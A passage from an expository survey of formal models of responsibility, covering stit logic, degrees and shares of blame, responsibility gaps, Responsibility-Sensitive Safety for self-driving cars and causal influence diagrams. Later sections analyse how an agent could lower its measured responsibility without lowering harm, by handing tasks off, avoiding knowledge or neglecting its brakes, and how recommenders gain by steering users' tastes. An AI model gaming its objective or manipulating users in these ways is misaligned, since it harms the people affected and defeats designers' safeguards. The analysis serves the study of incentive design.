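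*Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) notes that stit logic also treats the choices of different agents as independent. Any choice by one agent can occur together with any simultaneous choice by another. One agent's choice can still restrict another's later choices, as when a client must wait for a grant.

Responsibility is also hard to define for outcomes that take several steps. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, considers a case in which a board and then a governor make choices that lead to a man named Beach going free. The board's choice removes one way for Beach to remain in custody, and the governor's choice removes the last. Under one version of stit, *achievement* stit, the governor alone sees to it that Beach goes free, because the governor's choice makes his release certain. Shi finds it hard to accept that this makes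 the governor responsible.

### Degrees of responsibility

Some outcomes have many contributors, none of whom made the difference alone. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, handle this case by counting how many other things would have to change before one voter's choice became decisive. If N is the smallest such number, the voter's degree of responsibility is

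1/(N + 1).

After an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter in the majority became decisive, at 6–5, so each voter has degree 1/6. After a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority is already decisive without any switches (N = 0), so each has degree 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0. The degrees need not add up to 1, because each measures how close one voter came to being decisive.

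An agent's degree of responsibility can depend on how much detail the model contains. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, each has degree 1/2, because each throw would be decisive if the other had not thrown. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy still has degree 1/2 but Billy has 0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) acknowledges that there is not necessarily a right model.

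Chockler and Halpern distinguish *blame* from responsibility because blame depends on what the agent knew. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given the probabilities it assigned before acting. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. They add that a court may care more about what a doctor should have known than about what the doctor did know. Otherwise, an agent could reduce its blame by avoiding learning the facts.

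### Responsibility in a game

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, start with groups of players and then divide responsibility among individuals. They represent the interaction as a game tree, which also records what each player can observe before moving. They define three kinds of responsibility for a bad outcome:

- A group is *forward* responsible if, before play begins, it has a joint strategy that avoids the outcome whatever everyone else does.
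- A group is *strategically backward* responsible for a particular play if, at some point during it, the group could still have guaranteed avoiding the outcome, given what its members knew.
- A group is *causally backward* responsible if a different strategy of its own would have avoided the outcome while everyone else kept to theirs, whether or not the group could have known this.

In each case, no smaller part of the group may meet the same condition. Members of a group share what they know.

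The running example has three players. Player 1 chooses between mode A and mode B. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, player 3 sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses heads or tails. The outcome is bad if the two players' choices differ in mode A, or if player 3's choice differs from the coin in mode B.

No player can rule out a mismatch alone. Player 3 could always match in mode B, but would have to guess in mode A. Players 1 and 3 can rule out a mismatch if player 1 chooses mode B and player 3 copies the coin. Players 2 and 3 can do so if they agree on a side for mode A and player 3 copies the coin in mode B. These two pairs are the forward responsible groups.

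Baier and colleagues divide responsibility using the *Shapley value*, a standard way of sharing a joint result. The calculation treats the players as joining a group one at a time and credits the player whose arrival first enables the group to rule out a mismatch.

| Order of joining | Player who gets the credit |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
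| 3, 2, 1 | 2 |

Player 3 gets the credit in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. The other two players have 1/6 each. Chockler and Halpern's approach, applied to the same groups, would give all three players 1/2, because the smallest group containing each of them has two members. Player 3's membership in both pairs would make no difference.

The backward shares depend on what happened and, for the causal version, on what the players would have done otherwise.

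| Responsibility for a mismatch | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| strategic, after a mismatch in mode A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| strategic, after a mismatch in mode B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| causal, in mode A, if player 3 would have copied the coin in mode B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| causal, in mode B, if players 2 and 3 would have matched in mode A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

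In mode B, player 3 sees the coin and can match it, so player 3 has the whole strategic share. Player 1 has half of the causal share in the last row because choosing mode A would have avoided the mismatch, though player 1 could not have known this.

Baier and colleagues prove that, if no player forgets what they have seen or done, a group is forward responsible exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every possible bad play and no smaller group does. Player 3 alone fails this test because of mode A, but players 2 and 3 together pass it in both modes.

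In an election with eleven voters, each winning voter's causal share is 1/11 after an 11–0 vote and 1/6 after a 6–5 vote. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility for the same votes were 1/6 and 1. A designer who wants to divide a fixed penalty needs shares, but shares don't show how close the vote was. The strategic share measures power more than conduct. If the ballot is secret, it is 1/11 for each of the eleven voters after either vote, including those who voted for the loser, because nobody knew how the others would vote.

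### Other people's reactions

The causal version holds the others' strategies fixed, but those strategies may include reactions to what the agent does. In another of Baier and colleagues' examples, four bystanders arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, and each can save one. The first helps and the others do not, so at least one victim dies. If the last three would have refused to help whatever the others did, two of them would have had to change their behaviour to save all three victims, and each has a causal share of 1/3. If instead the fourth would have helped after seeing the third do so, the third could have saved everyone by helping. The third's share then rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

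An agent can also lose credit for an outcome because of how others react to its action. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote into a client's coffee, which neutralises an assassin's poison. If the assassin would have used the poison anyway, the bodyguard is causally responsible for the client's survival. But suppose the assassin is a friend of the bodyguard who poisons the coffee only after seeing the antidote go in, to make the bodyguard look important. The client would have survived without the antidote, so the bodyguard is not responsible. Baier and colleagues point out that every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation, on which Chockler and Halpern rely, still counts the antidote as a cause of survival. An objective that rewarded the bodyguard for neutralised poisonings would have the same defect, because it would reward the bodyguard for stopping a threat that the antidote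 provoked.

Baier and colleagues also disagree with Chockler and Halpern about the broken bottle, holding Suzy and Billy equally responsible because both threw and only physics determined whose rock arrived first. They argue that if two assassins shot someone at the same moment, a court would hold both responsible, whichever bullet struck first.

### Active and passive responsibility

A designer often has to judge one agent against an environment that is not itself open to blame. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines responsibility for this case using a temporal logic for finite histories. The definitions start with an *environment specification*, a condition that the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does. An environment strategy is *permitted* if it always satisfies this condition. Suppose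 the agent uses strategy s and the environment uses a permitted strategy e.

- The agent is *actively* responsible for an outcome if s produces it against every permitted environment strategy, and some other agent strategy avoids it against at least one.
- The agent is *passively* responsible if the outcome occurs when s meets e, and some other agent strategy would have avoided it against the same e.
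- The agent is *inexcusably* passively responsible if, in addition, that other strategy avoids the outcome against every permitted environment strategy against which s does.

Active responsibility applies the two conditions of deliberative stit to a whole strategy. Passive responsibility is the weaker reading of "could have prevented it".

*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) compares passive responsibility to an accusation in court. The accuser names a strategy that would have prevented the outcome. The agent can reply that this strategy would have done worse in other circumstances, but the excuse fails if there are no such circumstances.

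In De Giacomo and colleagues' example, a robot can water a plant in the morning, in the evening, at both times or never. Rain may also fall at any time, and it counts as watering.

| What the robot does | Rain | Outcome judged | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| waters morning and evening | any | watered at least once | active |
| never waters | none | not watered | passive, without excuse |
| waters in the morning only | evening only | watered more than once | passive, with an excuse |
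| never waters | evening only | watered at least once | none |

In the third row, the robot would have achieved exactly one watering by doing nothing, but it has an excuse, because doing nothing would have left the plant dry if no rain had come. In the second row, watering at both times would always have been at least as good at keeping the plant from drying out, so the robot has no excuse.

These verdicts depend on the environment specification. If the specification guarantees rain every evening, the plant gets water whatever the robot does, so the robot in the first row is no longer responsible for that. If the specification rules out rain, a robot that never waters becomes actively responsible for a dry plant. With some contractual assumptions, an agent can escape responsibility by making the assumption impossible to satisfy, but it cannot do that here because the environment can always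 satisfy its specification.

But some restrictions on the environment cannot be expressed as conditions on histories. The server with a "busy" light had an excuse for leaving it on, because some client might send requests only when the light is on. Suppose a designer wants to exclude that client but allow clients who always send requests and clients who never do. Any condition on histories that allows both must allow "light on, request", which the first kind can produce, and "light off, no request", which the second can produce. The client the designer wants to exclude produces only these two histories, so the condition allows that client too, and the server still has its excuse.

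### Before and after the event

De Giacomo and colleagues distinguish *attribution*, a judgement made after the event, from *anticipation*, made before it. An agent anticipates passive responsibility for an outcome if it would bear that responsibility against at least one permitted environment strategy. This links responsibility to the dominant and best-effort strategies used in synthesis:

- The agent anticipates passive responsibility for an outcome exactly when its strategy is not dominant for avoiding that outcome.
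- It anticipates inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort for avoiding that outcome.

Since best-effort strategies always exist and dominant ones may not, an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility but not always passive responsibility.

Attribution is harder in practice because a history does not show the environment's whole strategy. An investigator may know that a client sent no request while the busy light was on, but not what the client would have done with the light off. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute passive responsibility on a history if the agent would be responsible under at least one permitted environment strategy that fits the history. This favours the accuser, who needs to find only one such strategy under which the agent could have done better.

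An excuse must depend on what the agent knew when it chose. To check a history, De Giacomo and colleagues add the observed events to the environment specification, which can remove a valid excuse. Once the specification includes the evening rain, watering in the morning is certain to fail, and doing nothing looks strictly better. The robot in the third row then appears inexcusable, although they excuse it in their example.

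A definition of responsibility needs a further condition when an agent has several tasks. Parker and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both, and did neither. The robot is responsible for each failure on its own. They argue that it should not be responsible for the two failures together, because no strategy would have prevented both.

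### When nobody could have prevented it alone

A *responsibility gap* is an outcome that violates a requirement but for which no individual is responsible. Whether a gap exists depends on the definition of responsibility, as in the example where the two factories decide at the same time.

| Definition | 10 kg each, both dump | 20 kg each, only A dumps | 20 kg each, both dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| could have guaranteed prevention | both | nobody | nobody |
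| passive | both | A | nobody |
| active | nobody | A | both |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1 each | A 1, B 0 | 1/2 each |
| causal share | 1/2 each | A 1, B 0 | 1/2 each |
| strategic share | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

With 20 kg each, a factory that dumps guarantees that the fish die, so at least one factory is actively responsible whenever they die. With 10 kg each, neither factory guarantees their death, but each could have prevented it. A designer who used only one of these two definitions would miss one of the cases. The strategic share covers every case, but in the middle column it assigns half the responsibility to a factory that dumped nothing.

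Jiang and Naumov keep the definition in the first row but change the procedure so that B decides after seeing what A did. If A has not dumped, B can save the fish, so B is responsible if it dumps. The gap shrinks to the cases in which A dumps. They compare this procedure to traffic rules that settle which driver must give way.

*Higher-order responsibility* covers the remaining cases, where there is a gap because nobody is responsible for the outcome in the ordinary sense. An agent is second-order responsible for the gap if it could have guaranteed that the gap would not occur. If A had held back, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their death, so A is second-order responsible. Similarly, if nobody reviews a conference paper because nobody was asked to, the chair of the programme committee is second-order responsible.

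With three factories that each have 20 kg and decide in the order A, B, C, the orders work as follows.

| First factory to dump | Who is responsible | Order |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | first |
| B | B | second |
| A | A | third |

Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn and knowing the earlier actions, and the requirement can be met, then for any failure some agent is responsible at order n or lower. The proof works backwards from an acceptable combination of actions. If everyone before the last agent follows it, the last agent can guarantee success and is responsible for any failure. If everyone before the second-to-last agent follows it, that agent can guarantee that someone is responsible for any failure. Repeating this step back to the first agent uses at most n orders.

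The remedy does not work for simultaneous decisions. If both factories have 20 kg and neither sees the other's choice, the gap contains every case in which at least one of them dumps. Neither factory can guarantee avoiding the gap, because the other might dump. Neither is therefore second-order responsible, so the gap stays the same at every higher order.

Even with ordered moves, higher-order responsibility can exempt a contributor. If A dumps first and B then also dumps, only A is responsible. By holding back, A guarantees only that someone will be accountable, not that the fish will survive.

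The main alternative is to assign responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the outcome. If A holds back while B and C both dump, that group is B and C. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then blame each other, whereas higher-order responsibility singles out B. But the group definition at least includes C, who also dumped.

### Responsibility for a probability

Under all these definitions, an agent's choice either prevents an outcome or does not. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the approach to choices that only change the chance of an outcome. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and collide unless at least one of them stops. When braking, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

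For any group of agents, let v be the probability of the bad outcome when the group keeps its actual strategies and everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely. Suppose neither car brakes:

- v(both) = 1, since a crash is certain.
- v(car 1) = 0.6, since car 2 would brake.
- v(car 2) = 0.2, since car 1 would brake.
- v(nobody) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, since both would brake.

The Shapley value averages what each car adds to the probability over the two orders in which the cars can join:

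car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The two cars' degrees of responsibility sum to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash even if both cars brake, and nobody is responsible for it. Car 1 has the larger degree because braking would have been more effective for it. The same calculation applies to the other combinations.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability of a crash | Car 1's responsibility | Car 2's responsibility |
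|---|---|---|---|---|
| does not brake | does not brake | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| does not brake | brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| brakes | does not brake | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

A car that brakes has no responsibility, even if it slides into the other car. Degrees of responsibility separate the drivers' choices from the effect of the ice more precisely than a yes-or-no definition could. They depend only on strategies and probabilities, so they are the same whether or not a crash occurs. If car 1 does not brake and car 2 happens to stop in time, car 1's degree of responsibility for a crash is still 0.48.

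Responsibility also depends on how able each car is to avoid a crash. If car 2's brakes always worked, its degree of responsibility when neither car brakes would rise from 0.24 to 0.6, and car 1's would fall to 0.4. Mu and Najib consider it reasonable that the more able car should bear more responsibility.

The same feature lets an agent reduce its responsibility by reducing its own abilities. Suppose car 2's brakes do not work at all. Its choice at the junction then makes no difference, so its degree of responsibility is 0, while car 1's is 0.8 if neither car brakes. If car 2's operator let the brakes wear out, a model that starts at the junction treats that decision as part of the environment. To hold car 2 responsible, the designer must start the model earlier and include maintenance among car 2's options. This matters especially for an agent that tries to minimise its own responsibility,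 because neglecting its brakes would improve its score.

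## Using responsibility as part of an objective

A designer can give a self-driving car the objective of avoiding crashes, or of avoiding responsibility for them. No car can fully meet the first objective. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by other cars on a busy highway. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will swerve into it, and a designer could rule out such situations only by leaving the car parked. The paper proposes *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and makes up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

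### The safe following distance

The first RSS rule is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose one car follows another in the same lane, and the front car suddenly brakes. The rear car needs time to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. The minimum safe distance between them is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and brakes by at least b afterwards. B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

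For example, let both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | what the rear car covers at its current speed before it reacts | 15.0 |
| ½·a·ρ² | what it adds by accelerating meanwhile | 0.3 |
| (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b) | its braking distance from the 31 m/s it has then reached | 80.1 |
| − v_f² / (2B) | the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room | −56.3 |
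| d | minimum safe distance | 39.1 |

With a response time of one second, the rear car would need 60 metres. A higher B covers more front drivers but lengthens the distance. If B is infinite, the rear car has to treat the front car as already stationary, and needs 95 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an RSS software library, describes them as open to discussion and regulation.

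A distance shorter than d is *dangerous*. When the distance is dangerous, the rear car may accelerate by at most a for ρ seconds, and must then brake by at least b until the distance is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than B. This behaviour is the *proper response* in RSS, and a car is responsible for a crash if it failed to respond properly.

A proof by induction shows that a rear car following these rules never hits the front car. Before any crash, the distance must become dangerous. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop, so it either stops or regains a safe distance, and the argument starts again. The proof relies on the front car braking no harder than B, which the rear car assumes and the front car guarantees, as in a contract.

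RSS has similar rules for sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision can occur if every road user follows all of them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for cars following each other.

### Crashes without fault

A car that follows the rules can still crash if another driver breaks them. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops after 45 metres instead of 56, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 42 km/h. The front car is responsible because it exceeded the braking limit.

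When another driver fails to respond properly, RSS still requires a car to avoid the crash if it can do so with a *legal evasive manoeuvre*. A manoeuvre is legal if it respects the limits on braking and acceleration and the car's duties towards everyone else. Similarly, a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance. Software may implement only some of these rules. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the library does not yet include evasive manoeuvres, so a car with priority does not have to brake for one that breaks the rules.

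Some crashes have no clearly responsible party. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The rear car may be unable to stop or swerve in time. It is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the front car would keep a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The front car failed to do so, but it was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could have required the rear car to allow for a hidden stationary vehicle, but at 30 m/s it would have to stay at least 45 metres behind the front car, even with strong brakes. They consider this incompatible with normal highway driving.

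Cars can also collide when everybody follows the rules, if the physical model is wrong. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the distance formula misses some collisions that happen while both cars are still braking. Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s when the front car starts braking at 5 m/s². The rear car continues at the same speed for one second, then brakes at 9 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would come to rest behind the front car. But the rear car first gains 5.6 metres on the front car, so any smaller gap leads to a crash. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. The paper corrects the formula but warns that road conditions can change during braking. For example, a patch of ice could prevent the rear car from braking at the assumed rate.

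### Use in standards and tests

Koopman and colleagues report that Mobileye was using RSS in its fleet of automated test vehicles in 2019. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapted RSS to driver-assistance systems that brake for human drivers. The guarantee for this version also holds only if everyone complies.

The engineering association IEEE has since standardised assumptions of the kind RSS needs, though not RSS itself. Its standard 2846, published in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers of safety models must consider in certain scenarios. The standard excludes errors of perception and does not guarantee overall safety. Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors, chaired the working group until 2022, according to the group's status report (IEEE, 2022). IEEE (2026) lists an April 2025 guide to applying the standard and a May 2026 amendment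 that adds scenarios and types of road user.

Researchers have also used RSS to decide which crashes are worth studying. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) trained a program to cause crashes in a simulation, where it controlled a pedestrian at a crossing and the noise in a car's sensors. In most of the crashes it found, the car was not at fault under RSS. In one of these, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car. When Corso and colleagues rewarded the program only for crashes in which the car had responded improperly, it found more useful failures, such as one in which sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

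This helps engineers find faults to repair, but it may also hide crashes that a more cautious car would have avoided. Corso and colleagues used only the basic distance rules, without the duty to evade, so a car found not at fault might still have been able to prevent the crash.

### Trading responsibility against reward

Under RSS, a car must never be responsible for a crash. Mu and Najib instead let agents trade responsibility against reward. Each agent maximises

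expected reward − λ × degree of responsibility,

where λ is the weight given to responsibility. Mu and Najib look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no agent can improve its score by changing only its own strategy.

In their example of the two cars at the icy junction, car 1 has the more reliable brakes. Suppose driving on is worth 7 to car 1 and 3 to car 2, braking is worth nothing, and λ is 10. The table compares their objective with one that subtracts 10 times the probability of a crash from the value of each car's action. Each cell in the last two columns gives car 1's score, then car 2's.

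| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability of a crash | Penalty for responsibility | Penalty for the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | drives on | 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | −3, −7 |
| drives on | brakes | 0.6 | 2.2, 0 | 1, −6 |
| brakes | drives on | 0.2 | 0, 2.2 | −2, 1 |
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0, 0 | −1.2, −1.2 |

With the penalty for responsibility, each car does better by driving on, whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both drive on and are certain to crash. With the penalty for the crash itself, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one car brakes and the other drives on. In the third, each car brakes with probability 0.31, and the probability of a crash is 0.66.

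The responsibility penalty is weaker because the cars share the responsibility. If car 2 drives on, braking by car 1 reduces the probability of a crash by 0.8 but reduces car 1's degree of responsibility by only 0.64. Setting λ equal to the cost of a crash is not enough here, but a designer can compensate with a larger λ. At λ = 12, for example, car 1 brakes and car 2 drives on.

### Lowering responsibility without lowering harm

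An agent with such an objective may also reduce its measured responsibility without reducing the harm, for example by handing the decision to somebody else. Suppose a robot could safely carry a glass tank downstairs, but gives it to a careless helper, who drops it. The robot is not actively responsible, because a careful helper would not have dropped the tank. It is still passively responsible, since it could have carried the tank itself, and it has no excuse, because carrying it was always safe. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also remains 1.

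Definitions that divide responsibility into shares are more vulnerable. The robot's share is 1/2 under Baier and colleagues' definitions, because the helper could also have prevented the damage, and Mu and Najib's degree is also 1/2. If the tank passes through nine helpers, each of whom could have carried it safely, the robot's share falls to 1/10. If the robot had even a small chance of dropping the tank, it could not have guaranteed success, so its strategic share would be zero.

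An agent can also try to evade responsibility by avoiding knowledge. Suppose a robot must open one of two doors, and somebody is standing behind one of them. It could look through a window first, but it opens the left door without looking and hits the person. Passive and causal responsibility do not depend on what the robot knew, so not looking does not reduce them. The other measures depend on where the model starts. If the model starts at the doors, the robot could not have known which was safe. It then has no strategic responsibility, an excuse in the sense of De Giacomo and colleagues, and a degree of blame of 1/2 instead of 1. If the model includes the choice not to look, the robot had a sure way to avoid the harm, so it has full strategic responsibility and no excuse.

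RSS specifies when "but I couldn't see him" is a valid excuse. A road user counts as visible once nothing blocks the line between them and the car, so turning off a camera is not a valid excuse. Near a blind spot, the car must allow for hidden road users, but only for those who behave reasonably. It may assume, for example, that a child behind a parked car will not run into the road.

Finally, an agent can make somebody else's choice decisive. In the earlier example of two factories by a river, A has 20 kg of pollutant, B has 10 kg, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. If both dump everything, A alone is responsible under all of these definitions. If A first sends 10 kg to B and both then dump everything, the same 30 kg kills the fish, but B alone is responsible in a model that starts after the transfer. When the model includes the transfer, A is passively responsible, because it could have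 saved the fish by keeping all its pollutant. But A's strategic share is only 1/2, and it is no longer actively responsible, because B could have saved the fish by dumping less.

| Agent's responsibility | Hands over the tank | Does not look | Moves the pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | no | no | no |
| passive | yes | yes | yes |
| passive, if the model starts later | no | yes | no |
| strategic share | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
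| strategic share, if the model starts later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The basic RSS rules also allow a car to shift responsibility to the driver behind it. Suppose a human driver follows only 20 metres behind at 30 m/s and takes one second to react. If the front car brakes at the permitted 8 m/s² for no reason, and the human then brakes equally hard, the cars collide and the human is responsible. The duty to evade rules this out only if the human has already failed to respond properly and the front car has a legal way to escape the danger.

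### Less control, or less protection?

The main argument for limiting an objective to the agent's own responsibility is that doing so gives the agent less reason to control other people. Suppose car 1 is going to drive on at the icy junction, but car 2 can pay to block car 1's road and then drive on safely.

| Car 2's objective | Best score without the roadblock | Score with it, before paying | Most it would pay |
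|---|---|---|---|
| penalty for the crash | −6 | 3 | 9 |
| penalty for responsibility | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| RSS, if car 2 must otherwise brake | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Under RSS, car 2's only reason to block the road would be to avoid having to brake, because a crash caused by car 1 does not count against it. Mu and Najib's objective gives it a stronger reason. Once car 2 can block the road, not doing so adds to its responsibility. Even if it brakes, its degree of responsibility rises from 0 to 0.36, because it could have prevented the crash entirely.

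Such objectives can allow preventable harm, as when a car with the right of way fails to brake for someone who breaks the rules. Passive responsibility covers these cases and, if the model starts early enough, blocks all three kinds of evasion. But it does so by counting everything the agent could have prevented, including by force against other people, so a definition that is hard to evade can give the agent more reason to control others.

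The RSS duty to evade suggests a compromise based on whether the agent could have prevented the harm by permitted means. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly interprets RSS as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving. With this approach, the designer has to list the permitted means, and the agent will not prevent harm that only other means could avoid. For example, if a driver could avoid hitting a child only by braking at 10 m/s², RSS with a limit of 8 m/s² would not allow braking that hard.

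## When a learning agent gains by influencing its inputs

In the icy junction example, a short table of scores showed what a car would gain by blocking another driver's road. People who train learning agents rarely have such a table, because they choose an objective and a training method, and training may find a strategy nobody anticipated. But they can often draw a diagram of which variables affect which, and use it to check whether the agent could gain by influencing a particular input.

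### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* joins variables with arrows, where an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The arrows never form a loop. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use three kinds of node:

- A *decision node* is a variable whose value the agent chooses. Arrows into it show what the agent knows when it chooses.
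- A *utility node* is a number that the agent tries to make as large as possible.
- A *chance node* is any other variable. The environment sets its value, sometimes in response to the agent's decision.

In their running example, an app recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user as fit as possible. Fitness is the utility node and depends on the user's calories and activity. The app cannot observe activity, so it relies on a step count. The diagram has arrows from activity to the step count and to fitness, from the step count to the recommendation, and from the recommendation to fitness. In this diagram, the app responds to the user's activity but cannot change it.

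But suppose people who eat too little become too tired to exercise. The diagram then needs another chance node for later activity, with an arrow from the recommendation and an arrow to fitness. The app can now improve its score by changing how active the user is.

### A test for control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to gain utility by way of a variable X. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent chose d instead of its actual choice. Let U(X_d) be the utility that would result if X took that value while the agent kept its actual choice. There is a *control incentive* on X if some d gives

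E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal strategy, given what the agent has observed. In other words, the agent's effect on X makes a difference to its score, apart from any other effects of the same decision.

The graphical test uses only the arrows in the diagram. A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

To see why, suppose that there is no such path. Either the decision does not affect X, so X_d is the same as X, or X does not affect the utility, so replacing X changes nothing. Now suppose that there is a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every node along the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The best choice is 1, for a utility of 1. Replacing X with the value it would have had after a choice of 0 lowers the utility to 0, so this model has a control incentive on X. ∎

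Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses which posts to show a user. Its designers want the posts to suit the user's interests, and they use clicks to measure how well they do. They do not want the system to make the user's opinions more extreme so that the clicks become easier to predict.

| Variable | Kind of node | Affected by the posts? | Affects clicks? | Control incentive possible? |
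|---|---|---|---|---|
| user's original opinions | chance | no | yes | no |
| system's model of those opinions | chance | no | yes | no |
| posts to show | decision | – | yes | – |
| user's opinions after seeing the posts | chance | yes | yes | yes |
| clicks | utility | yes | – | yes |

The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing the user's later opinions. The click objective adds up both effects without distinguishing them. The test also flags the clicks themselves, which the designers want the agent to influence, so they still have to decide which flagged variables to protect.

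The system would gain if it could choose the user's original opinions, but it has no way to affect them. Everitt and colleagues proposed a test in 2019 that flagged such variables too, because it required only that changing a variable be useful. The 2021 version also requires that the agent be able to change it.

### When steering a user pays

A path shows that steering the user's opinions could pay, but whether it does depends on the numbers. Suppose ordinary recommendations earn an average of 0.5 clicks each. The recommender can instead narrow the user's taste by showing posts about a single subject. The first ten of these earn only 0.3 clicks each, but once the taste has narrowed, each later one earns 0.8. Over n items, where n is at least 10, steering earns

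10 × 0.3 + 0.8(n − 10) = 0.8n − 5,

while ordinary recommendations earn 0.5n. Steering is therefore better if 0.3n > 5, which first happens at 17 items.

| Items in total | Clicks from ordinary recommendations | Clicks from steering |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 75.0 |

Many learning agents have no fixed horizon and instead weight each reward γ times as much as the one before it, for some γ below 1. Steering then yields more total weighted reward than not steering if 0.3(1 − γ¹⁰) + 0.8γ¹⁰ > 0.5, which means γ above about 0.91. A designer may choose γ to make training stable, without realising that it also determines whether the recommender gains by changing people's tastes.

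Over 100 posts, the best strategy steers the user's taste and earns 75 clicks. If the user saw the same posts but kept the taste they would have had under ordinary recommendations, each post would still earn 0.3 clicks, for a total of 30. The difference of 45 clicks comes entirely from the change in taste, so the agent has a control incentive under the definition.

Over ten items, the agent does best by leaving the taste alone. It may still have a control incentive in the formal sense, because the definition requires only that the two averages differ. If narrowing the taste would reduce clicks on ordinary posts, the agent's effect on taste matters to its score.

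The gain from steering also depends on whether the recommender can tell which users are steerable. Suppose only some are, and the recommender learns whether a user is one of them only after showing ten narrow posts. It then goes back to ordinary posts for the others, and gets 48 clicks from each over 100 items instead of 50. Trying to steer everybody increases total clicks if more than about 7 per cent of users are steerable. But a recommender that can recognise steerable users in advance gains 25 clicks from each of them, however rare they are.

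*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme case. A system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who initially rates them at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and rates each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step, it converts him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

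Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can apply to influence that most people would welcome. The numbers would also fit a pupil who hates practising the piano until they become good at it. The mathematics shows that a system gains by changing somebody, but not whether the change is wrong. To call the change manipulation, we must also judge that the system should have responded to the person's taste or belief without changing it.

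### What the test leaves open

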